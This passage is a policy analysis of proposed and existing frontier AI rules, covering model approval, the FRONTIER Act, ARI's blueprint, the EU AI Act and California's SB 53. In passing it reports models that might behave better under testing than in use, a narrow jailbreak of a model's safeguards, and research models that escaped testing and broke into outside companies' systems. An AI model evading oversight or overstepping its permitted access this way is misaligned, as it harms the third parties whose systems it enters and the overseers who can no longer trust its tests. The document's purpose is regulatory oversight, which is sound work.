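Every patient who takes a medicine takes the same molecule, so regulators can combine the experiences of thousands of patients into one estimate of its risks. Carpenter and Ezell point out that an AI model is much harder to define. Fine-tuning and surrounding software can change what it does, so a regulator would have to decide which changes require a new application and whether an incident involving one version is evidence about the next.

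One answer is to approve a configuration, meaning the weights together with their safeguards and permitted users, and to require another review when a change makes it more dangerous. Anthropic uses a similar rule to decide when a developer must publish a new system card, which describes a model's abilities and test results. A new card is due if a model is materially more capable in one of the four risk areas than anything the developer has deployed before. It is also due if the developer releases a model under materially weaker safeguards than it used for an earlier model of comparable or greater capability.

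Under that rule, A's August update would need another review only if it made M considerably more dangerous or weakened its protections. People could disagree about what "materially" covers, and A would be the first to decide whether an update qualified. But drug regulators also rely on legal definitions of a new product, so needing a definition is no reason to give up on approval. The rule does much less to address versions of M that other people make.

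### Dangers that nobody has thought to test for

Carpenter and Ezell regard uncertainty as perhaps the most important obstacle. Drug regulators know most of what can go wrong, so they can look for a harm such as liver damage and estimate how often a medicine causes it. Nobody can yet estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe in a comparable way, and there may be possible harms that nobody has thought of.

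Testers usually rely on red-teaming, in which they try to make a model misbehave. This works best for finding dangers they have already imagined. Financial regulators had the same problem before the 2008 crisis, when their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. An advanced model might also learn in training to behave better during tests than in use.

Carpenter and Ezell reply that regulators learn. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the federal government inspect medicines and remove them from the market, but not block them before sale. Review before sale followed in the 1930s, after crises and advances in pharmacology and statistics, and in 1962 Congress began to require proof that a drug worked. On this view, lighter rules for AI could produce the knowledge a later approval scheme would need. The history also supports first giving an agency the power to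 recall models, then adding prior approval once the tests are better. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a catastrophe may come before regulators have learned enough.

An approval scheme can also be useful without an estimate of the probability of disaster. Regulators could ask whether a model gives an attacker substantially more help than the tools he already has, which is much easier to measure and is roughly what Anthropic asked about the Amazon findings. But this test alone would let risk build up gradually, because each new model might be only slightly more dangerous than the one before. Regulators would also need some absolute limits, at least for the four risks that Anthropic lists.

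Unknown dangers are a problem for firm licensing as well as model approval. An inspector who reviews a firm's safety plan has no better idea of what the plan leaves out than an examiner who tests a model has of what the tests miss.

### Delay

The most common political objection is that approval would slow innovation without making anyone safer. Amodei supplies some evidence for this in the same essay that calls for binding rules on AI. He complains that new drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through American and European regulation, and predicts that AI-designed drugs will overload the system. He argues that the two cases differ because AI brings new dangers that emerge quickly, whereas drug regulation rests on overly pessimistic assumptions about drugs. But an AI regulator could develop the same backlog and become just as overcautious.

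The delays of 2026 were much shorter. Fable was unavailable for less than three weeks, and GPT-5.6 was restricted for about two. Even delays this short hurt developers. OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default," according to The Journal. The delays also hurt users, since the organizations cut off from Mythos were using it to defend computer systems.

The safety gain from the Fable withdrawal looks small. Anthropic says it spent the time working with the government on a classifier against one narrow technique, and that the classifier also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. But this was a single, improvised case. A planned review might find something more serious, or catch a problem before hundreds of millions of people had access to the model.

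Legislators could limit the cost by requiring approval only for models that are likely to advance one of the dangerous capabilities, and by letting testing begin during development. They could also let trusted partners use the model during the review, as happened with GPT-5.6. Carpenter and Ezell observe that the main cost of approval regulation comes from the tests rather than the agency's decision, and large AI developers already run many of those tests. OpenAI said it had spent 700,000 hours of processor time trying to hack GPT-5.6, according to Fortune.

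A statutory deadline would help most, but legislators would have to decide what happens if the agency misses it. Letting the firm release its model anyway would make approval similar to the blocking powers Congress is now considering. Someone who believes that a single bad release could kill a great many people should prefer to make the firm wait, at least for the few models that raise that possibility.

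### Tests that go out of date

Even a good test can show only what people knew how to make the model do at the time. Before Fable's launch, the U.S. government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organizations spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards, according to Anthropic. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Three days after the release, the government acted on a narrow bypass that somebody else had found. Anthropic expects people to find universal jailbreaks eventually.

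Regulators could treat approval as provisional. Drug regulators demand further studies after a medicine goes on sale, collect reports of side effects, and can change the label or withdraw the product. An AI regulator could likewise make a model's approval depend on prompt incident reports and repeated tests.

Medicine's record on studies after approval is discouraging, however. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The drugs' makers had committed to 85 further studies, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments. Once a product is earning money, its maker has less reason to look for problems, and the regulator can no longer use its strongest threat, which is to refuse approval.

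Much of the work after an AI model's release is watching how people use it. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempted jailbreaks, and it is creating a team to monitor reports of new jailbreaks around the clock. A regulator could require both practices as conditions of approving a single model, but it would have to inspect the company to check that it was following them.

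## Proposals that combine firm oversight with power over single models

Testing a model and inspecting its developer can each expose a failure that the other would miss. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) built its August 2026 blueprint on this argument. ARI reasoned that evaluations can show that a model crossed a danger threshold and its developer did nothing about it, while examinations of the company can show that nobody ran the evaluations.

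Suppose developer A's safety framework commits it to restrict any model that can carry out a cyberattack unaided. A's own tests put its model M below that threshold, so an inspector reading A's files would find nothing wrong. But government testers run M and find that it can carry out such an attack, and every customer already has full access to it. Now suppose A ships the August update without repeating its tests. An inspector would see that A had no test records for August, but testers who have only the June version would notice nothing.

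Combining firm oversight with power over single models helps more when inspectors and testers miss different problems. If each group misses a quarter of serious problems and their errors are unrelated, one problem in sixteen gets past both. If they work from the same list of dangers, the share that gets past both could stay close to a quarter.

### ARI's blueprint

ARI's thresholds are 10^26 FLOP for a model and $100 million in yearly training spending. Because the blueprint counts internal use as deployment, its deployment rules would apply to M from March, when A's staff started using it, rather than from its release in June.

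Each developer would write a safety framework covering five areas: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, offensive cyber operations, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and models acting outside human control. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for these frameworks. It could tighten the standards but not lower the level of safety they require.

Examiners would then check whether a developer follows its framework, which ARI calls compliance, and whether the framework meets the federal standards, which ARI calls adequacy. Ball's private auditors would at first check mostly compliance.

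Government staff would do all of this work at first, because ARI sees no healthy market of independent verification organizations (IVOs) today. If such a market develops, the government and an IVO chosen by the developer would both check compliance in each area. Later, two IVOs, one of them chosen by the government, could do most of that work. The government would keep a share of the examinations throughout and would always judge adequacy itself.

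In an emergency, senior officials could halt a model's development, internal use or release, or recall a model already in service. Their order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. To extend it, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The order would also lapse if the court took too long to rule.

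ARI expects officials to use this power rarely, because each framework would have to state when the developer must stop. If examiners and a developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would halt further development or deployment until they settled the dispute. ARI proposes no deadline for this, so a developer losing revenue every week might give in to a weak objection.

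### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a U.S. House bill, proposes a similar combination but relies much more on private verifiers. Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts) introduced it on July 23, 2026. It sorts developers into three tiers, and those in a higher tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

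| Tier | Who qualifies | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report when deploying a new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register; send the government regular summaries of risks from internal use |
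| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Retain an IVO to assess whether its safety measures are adequate |

The revenue and spending totals include a developer's affiliates, which should stop a company from dividing its research among subsidiaries. But in what looks like a drafting error, the bill defines affiliates only by control "through an intermediary," so a subsidiary that the company owns directly might not count.

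The annual auditor checks compliance, while the IVO judges adequacy, a judgment ARI would never delegate. The IVO must decide whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. It therefore assesses the whole company but applies a test for individual models, much as a drug regulator weighs a drug's benefits against its side effects. The test would be hard to apply because, as Carpenter and Ezell pointed out, nobody can yet estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe.

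### Licenses for the verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would license independent verification organizations (IVOs), not developers. An applicant would have to prove its independence from the AI industry and submit its methods to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if the IVO lost its independence, if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to fall short. In the last case, an IVO could keep its license by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored.

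The bill would require something like a license from large developers, who could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. But the statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the Under Secretary could not reject it because a company is unsafe. The penalty for not filing is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is small for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI.

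Suppose A is in the top tier and its IVO finds its safeguards inadequate, though no disaster seems near. A would have 14 days to describe its planned response. The IVO would then have a week to give its opinion of the plan. A would have to pass that opinion to the government and publish a redacted version of the assessment. It could face fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to respond or for misleading the government.

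The bill does not clearly punish A if it replies on time but says it will do very little. The Attorney General could act if A broke its own framework, and the Commerce Department might address this in the rules it must write on when corrective action is mandatory. As the text stands, though, a regulator that could suspend a firm license would have a stronger response to a badly run company.

IVO assessments might also never begin. Developers would have up to a year to hire an IVO, starting when the government licensed the first one with room for a client. If no suitable organization applied for a license, even the largest developers would face only their annual compliance audits. ARI's proposal avoids this problem by using government examiners.

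The bill tries to attract IVOs by protecting them from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, unless an IVO's willful misconduct causes death or serious injury. ARI opposes such protection when the public depends on the private examination, as it would here. With that protection, an IVO's main reason to be careful would be fear of losing its license, and the government might hesitate to revoke a license if there were only two or three IVOs.

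### The emergency power

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a single model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk." This power would apply to frontier developers in all three tiers. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, an autonomous cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading control.

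The bill's limit to "imminent" catastrophic risks is looser than it sounds, because the bill defines them as "present or impending". The risk has to exist now or soon, but the harm could come later.

The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days and needs only a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, and could ask for a hearing afterwards. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with new findings. An order could be narrow, for example by allowing M to stay in service while its classifiers were on, and it would normally cover modified versions of M. Violations carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and willful violations carry up to ten years in prison.

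The bill is weakest on judicial review. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. The Secretary could therefore shut down a model for as long as Anthropic's Fable 5 was shut down in June, and the shutdown could end before any judge considered whether the danger was real. ARI's blueprint would require the government to go to court within three days, and Anthropic's draft bill would require it to persuade a judge first.

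The FRONTIER Act would still improve on what happened in June. The Secretary would have to describe the danger and state what would end the order, whereas the directive to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern. Under the bill, any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. Officials could perhaps avoid that limit by giving another reason, such as keeping technology from foreign nationals.

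### Thresholds that can only rise

The Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The Under Secretary must also set them to cover the developers who pose catastrophic risks, taking account of more efficient algorithms. As algorithms improve, a dangerous model takes less compute to train, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold.

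Mertens and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given test score falls 7.5-fold in two years. If the same were true of dangerous capabilities, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched in two years by one that takes about 1.3 × 10^25, which would fall outside the law. The compute needed for weapons or hacking capabilities could fall faster or slower than that.

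Allowing increases in the threshold makes sense because more models pass 10^26 every year, many of them probably harmless. Allowing only increases also assures startups that an agency will not gradually extend the law to them. But Congress would have to pass another law to cover a small, dangerous model. ARI's regulator would instead have to review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle, adjust it as compute became a worse guide to capability, and eventually adopt a definition based on capabilities.

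### Access for development and evaluation

The FRONTIER Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except when the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate that model. Without some exception, A would have to publish its report on M before outside testers had finished testing it. The exception is hard to apply, though, because companies often use an early version for real work while also sending the developer comments.

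Suppose A gives M to 50 companies in April. If A describes this as evaluation, it does not have to produce a report until June. If A describes the same access as a confidential deployment for security reasons, it can postpone publication but must send the report to the Under Secretary immediately. A therefore has a reason to describe the access as evaluation. The bill requires regulations on what counts as a substantial modification of a model, but not on what counts as a primary purpose. A limit on the number of outside users, or on how long they could have access, would make the exception harder to abuse.

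Other provisions narrow this gap. A would have to report a serious incident whether or not it had deployed the model, and the emergency power covers development and internal use separately. A top-tier developer's IVO would also assess internal use. The main remaining problem is that the government might not see A's account of a model's risks until dozens of companies were already using the model.

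### The rewrite and the new Congress

By late November, Trahan was rewriting the bill. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. It would also leave stricter state laws in force. Trahan released a summary on November 19 but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so it is not yet clear whether she would change the thresholds or the definition of "deploy."

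Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The July bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring, but it will expire with the current Congress in January unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, enough to pass a bill in the House but four votes short of ending a Senate filibuster and well short of overriding a veto in either chamber.

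A Republican partner is therefore valuable, and the July version of the bill may have a better chance of becoming law than a stronger one written by Democrats alone. The bill would also compete with other proposals. Senator Mark Warner wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to lead a process for testing and verifying models, while Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists.

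### OpenAI's evaluation without a veto

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to submit their models for government evaluation before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that evaluates frontier models, would carry out the evaluation. But CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that analyzed the plan line by line, concluded that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models.

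Even with enough staff, CAISI could only issue warnings. A warning would still matter, because OpenAI also proposed that developers be liable for severe harms, with no blanket protection for those that followed the rules. A developer that released a model after a bad evaluation would struggle to argue in court that it had not known of the danger. However, as the institute points out, the plan includes liability only as a general principle and does not define "severe risk".

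Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Secretary could stop a model, but developers would not have to give the government a model to test before or after release. Adding OpenAI's mandatory evaluation to the Act's emergency power would come close to model approval, except that a developer would not have to keep waiting if the agency missed its deadline.

OpenAI's plan also relies on private assessors to check developers. The institute doubts this is the best choice while there are only about five frontier laboratories, because government assessors could be faster and more independent than an industry built from scratch. This reasoning supports ARI's decision to start with government examiners.

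### Where each authority relies on the other

A regulator with both kinds of power can stop a dangerous model even if the company that built it followed every procedure. If a government laboratory found a danger in M that A had missed, the Secretary could suspend M without closing A. The suspension could cover A's internal use of M as well as its customers' access.

Combining the two powers does not cover more developers when both have the same trigger. The FRONTIER Act's firm duties and its emergency power both apply only to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary could not suspend a dangerous model from a company that had never begun training a model that large.

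The Act gives the Secretary a strong power over the companies it covers, but often little evidence on which to use it. A laboratory that spent $3 billion on a frontier model, used it only internally and sold nothing would have revenue below $50 million, so it would need no safety framework, auditor or IVO. It would also publish no report, because it would not deploy the model. The Secretary could suspend the model at any time but might not learn of a danger until the laboratory reported an incident.

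An employee might warn the government earlier. The Act would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially, but ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations of the law itself. The Act also would not protect employees from retaliation. The sponsors' June draft of a broader bill included whistleblower protections, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

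The evidence is much better for the largest developers. An IVO, which is a private assessor, would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk it found to the Secretary within 72 hours. But the Secretary could act on this evidence only if the IVO noticed the danger, and each might rely too much on the other. An IVO may hesitate to call a risk imminent when that could shut down its client's main product, and the Secretary may treat the IVO's silence as proof that the model is safe.

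Congress could reduce this dependence by letting the government test models itself and penalize inadequate safeguards before the danger becomes an emergency. ARI's blueprint includes both powers, but it would require a large and expert federal staff. ARI admits that the government probably could not examine every developer continuously as the number of companies and models grew, so it leaves a role for private verifiers.

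## What the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require of firms and of models

ARI's blueprint and the FRONTIER Act are only proposals, but the European Union and California already have laws that set requirements for both firms and models. Neither law requires a license. The EU AI Act bases its requirements on the model, and some of them extend to the developer's own practices. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on a document in which the company describes how it manages risk. A regulator who doubts a developer's safety practices can do much more under the European law than under California's, though lawyers disagree about whether the European law applies to a model that the developer never releases.

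### How a model comes under the EU act

The EU act covers every general-purpose AI model, a much larger group than frontier models. Under Article 53, a developer must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers have further duties for models with "systemic risk," those whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives examples including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and offensive hacking.

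Article 51 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. In 2025 the European Commission said the threshold was meant to capture models at least as capable as the most advanced so far. That is already out of date, because Grok 3 passed 10^26 FLOP in February 2025. Developer A's model M, at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, is far above the European threshold. The foreign rival that arrives in December, at 8 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the European threshold but below California's.

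The threshold creates only a presumption, so a developer whose model is above it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Hannes Snellman's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's annotated copy of the act, lists the criteria, which include the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission could therefore designate the small model that A distils from M in October. It can also raise or lower the threshold, whereas the FRONTIER Act would allow only increases.

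The Commission's power to designate models below the compute threshold is a reasonable answer to the complaint that compute is a poor proxy for danger, but the Commission has to notice such a model first. Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, but no one has to report a model that stays below it.

Article 55 gives the developer of a model with systemic risk four more duties: to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; to assess and reduce its systemic risks; to track and report serious incidents; and to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. All four concern a particular model, but a company can hardly protect a model without also securing its offices, networks and staff.

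### The company's framework and the model's report

Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough. The details are in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter calls for each company to write a framework for assessing and managing systemic risk across its models. It also calls for a separate report on each model that applies the framework to that model. These reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

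The model reports cover more than test results. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, points out that a company must describe how it has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also outline the techniques it plans to use to develop the model further over the next six months, including the use of other AI systems. A regulator reading these reports would learn a good deal about the company's research that a simple product review would not show.

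The Code also has something like an internal approval process. A company that signs it promises to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if the company itself has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The Commission can later disagree, but A would not have to wait for its consent before releasing M.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A company that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission another adequate means of compliance, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

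### What the Commission can do

The duties for new models began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now start by requesting information under Article 91, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.

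The European Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing to answer a request can be enough to bring a fine, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

Together these powers are closer to the blocking power that American senators want than to an approval scheme, since A may release M without prior approval. But unlike the Secretary of Commerce under the FRONTIER Act, the Commission can act against inadequate safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent.

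### What California requires

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) has two triggers, one based on the model and one on the company. Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. The count includes the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which settles one of the counting questions that Ball and Ramakrishnan raised. A frontier developer whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large" frontier developer and has heavier duties. SB 53 defines affiliates by direct or indirect control, which avoids the apparent drafting error in the FRONTIER Act.

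A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased weights. The company must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

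SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a report when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Smaller developers mostly have to provide basic information, such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same way as the FRONTIER Act does.

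California's SB 53 addresses internal use directly, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists several provisions on it. A company must explain in its framework how it assesses catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must review its assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of these assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it proposes.

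A would therefore have duties toward California in March, when its staff start to use M. But the office receives only a summary of what A chose to assess, and it cannot demand to test M or tell A to delay using it.

The table compares the main duties under both laws. "Firm-wide" means that a duty concerns how the company operates, even if one of its models triggered it.

| Law | Duty | Who must do it | Firm-wide or per-model |
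|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Keep documentation, inform companies that build on the model, summarize training content | Developers of general-purpose models, with some open-source exceptions | Per-model |
| EU AI Act | Adopt a copyright policy | Developers of general-purpose models | Firm-wide |
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission that a model reaches 10^25 FLOP | Its developer | Per-model |
| EU AI Act | Evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents | Developers of models with systemic risk | Per-model |
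| EU AI Act | Secure the model and its physical infrastructure | Developers of models with systemic risk | Per-model in law, largely firm-wide in practice |
| EU Code of Practice | Write and follow a safety and security framework | Companies that sign the chapter | Firm-wide |
| EU Code of Practice | Send the AI Office a report on each model | Companies that sign the chapter | Per-model |
| SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | Firm-wide |
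| SB 53 | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers | Per-model |
| SB 53 | Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Firm-wide |
| SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Per-model |
| SB 53 | Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers | Firm-wide |

California's revenue test leaves the same gap as the FRONTIER Act's. A laboratory that keeps its model in-house and sells nothing does not have to have a framework, publish a report or send the state summaries of internal risks. Its remaining duties are mainly to report incidents and protect whistleblowers. The EU act has no revenue test for systemic risk, so a laboratory could not avoid it by earning little. It is much less clear whether a laboratory could avoid it by keeping its model in-house.

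### A model that never reaches the European market

If firm A intends to release model M in Europe, the EU AI Act fairly clearly requires it to consider M's risks while training it and while staff use it from March to June. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), the Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pretraining run, and the duties continue throughout it. But if A decides in May to keep M for its own researchers, it is uncertain whether the act ever applied to M.

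The argument that the act did not apply begins with Article 2. The act applies to a developer that places a general-purpose model "on the market." For an AI system (a model together with the software that makes it usable), the act also applies when the developer puts the system "into service," which includes supplying it for the developer's own use. The legislators used "into service" only for systems, which suggests they meant to leave out models that stay inside a company.

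Two other articles support this reading. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* relies on both to conclude that the act regulates only models placed on the EU market.

The argument for coverage depends on Recital 97, one of the introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret the EU AI Act's articles. Under Recital 97, a developer that builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service has also placed the model on the market. Pistillo thinks this is the most persuasive route to covering internal use. A model can do little useful work in a company until engineers connect it to an interface, tools and data, which makes it part of a system.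 If A gave such a system to its staff in Paris, it would put the system into service in the Union, and M would count as on the market.

That reasoning follows the text closely, but the same recital contains an exception. The duties for models do not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A could probably rely on this exception if its staff used M only to sort their email, but it would have more trouble if M wrote most of the code for A's commercial products.

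A court might also give the whole recital little weight. EU courts do not let a recital override an article, and no article provides that internal use places a model on the market. But discounting the recital would also weaken the exception for internal processes, which appears only there.

Pistillo's second route is to read "placing on the market" broadly. The act's definition requires only that a developer supply the model commercially in the Union for the first time, for distribution or use, with or without charge. The EU's law on products linked to deforestation treats use in a trader's own business as commercial activity. The Commission's guidelines list using a model for internal processes as an example of placing it on the market. Pistillo himself doubts this argument because it strains the ordinary meaning of the words and removes most of the difference between "placing on the market"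 and "putting into service."

The practical consequences also favor covering general-purpose models used internally. Pistillo argues that if the act applied to internal AI systems but not to the general-purpose models inside them, it could cover a company's weaker, specialized tools while omitting the most capable and dangerous ones. In A's case, covering only the system would achieve little, because the duties to evaluate M and reduce its systemic risks come from the act's rules for models.

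### The exception for research

Even if the EU AI Act generally covers internal use, Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a developer builds and uses for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. AI companies increasingly use their best models to help build the next ones. If that work is "scientific research," the Act could exempt the internal use that worries regulators most.

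Pistillo thinks the exception is narrow because the words "specifically" and "sole" exclude a model with several purposes, such as M, which A's staff also use for ordinary programming. The act's recitals also distinguish scientific research from product-oriented research, which is exempt only until the resulting system goes into use. He separates the two by analogy with EU chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would be scientific, while finding ways to use chips more efficiently in training would be product-oriented.

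The analogy is helpful but not decisive. Pistillo admits that some scientific research, such as the work at the Large Hadron Collider, is enormous, and that EU privacy law interprets research broadly to include applied and privately funded work. The purpose of AI research can also change, as when a company starts with a general question about how models learn and then uses the answer to train its next product.

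Geography limits coverage more, since firm A might let only its American staff use model M. The EU AI Act covers foreign AI systems whose output people use in the Union, so it could apply if M wrote code in California that A's engineers then used in Paris. But that provision refers to systems, and it is less clear that using the code in Paris would also count as placing the model on the European market, which would trigger the duties under Article 55.

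The act seems best read as covering a general-purpose model once a company's European staff use it, inside a working system, for something that matters to the company's products. On that reading, the act would cover M in March if A had such staff, but it still wouldn't cover a model that A had only trained and tested.

### Models that escape during testing

The incidents of 2026 happened mostly during testing. OpenAI found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the attack on Hugging Face (Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). Andrš argues that the act may cover models even if their developers never release them. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

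In *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (Huxiu, 2026), the Chinese legal commentator Zhang Ying identifies a structural gap in the EU AI Act. The act's definitions of a model, a provider and placing on the market all assume a finished product that somebody supplies to others, but an unreleased research model can cause serious damage before it fits any of them.

A Commission official said the Commission will not apply the AI Act's rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official believes happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico, which reported the remark in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, expects this broad interpretation to provoke the first legal clashes with AI companies.

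The companies would have a good case, because placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use, and a model that breaks into someone's servers has not been supplied to anyone. The theory would also apply the law only after the escape, which is too late for Article 55's main purpose of making developers evaluate and contain a model before it does harm. It might still justify an incident report or a demand for corrective action.

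### When a published framework is weak

California has the opposite problem, because its law plainly covers internal use but the state can do little about a poor framework. Suppose A's framework clearly says that A will wait until after release to test whether M can help with biological weapons, and A follows it exactly. The state could do little, because SB 53 requires A to explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk but sets no minimum level of safety.

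The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or send a compliant version of a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a false or misleading statement, or fails to follow its own framework. None of these grounds clearly covers a framework that is honest and complete but inadequate. The attorney general could argue that a very vague framework does not really "describe" what the law requires, but A's framework is specific.

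A developer may also respond to this arrangement by promising less, since modest commitments are easier to keep and breaking a commitment can bring a penalty. Publication discourages this to some extent, because customers, investors and journalists can compare the developer's framework with those of its rivals and ask why it tests later than they do. If the developer weakens its framework, it has to explain the change publicly. These pressures are informal, and they are weakest for risks that outsiders cannot judge.

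California could not stop M even if A clearly violated SB 53. A could pay the fine, which is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, and keep M in service. The European Commission could argue that A had failed to assess and reduce systemic risk, regardless of what A had committed to in its framework, and could restrict M on that basis. The Commission would still have to decide how much risk reduction is enough, since Article 55 does not specify a level either.

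*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* finds that the provisions on internal use in New York's RAISE Act are nearly identical to California's, including the quarterly summaries. Illinois's SB 315 goes further. Huxiu reports that it names development among the activities that trigger regulation, and describes the law's annual third-party audits as an indirect way to control what happens during training. Most disclosure duties in the state laws still begin with deployment.

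An independent auditor could discover that A had broken its framework, which California might otherwise learn only from a whistleblower or an incident. But an auditor checking compliance would not object to late testing if that was what A had promised. Illinois therefore makes violations harder to hide but does not solve the problem of weak frameworks.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On August 29, 2026, within a month of the Commission gaining its new powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, in two sets that press reports often merge. According to Mondaq, the first set concerned safety, security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content and had not joined informal talks about compliance. The requests to these companies therefore mostly reflect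 a dispute over copyright and transparency, rather than a suspicion that the companies had lost control of their models.

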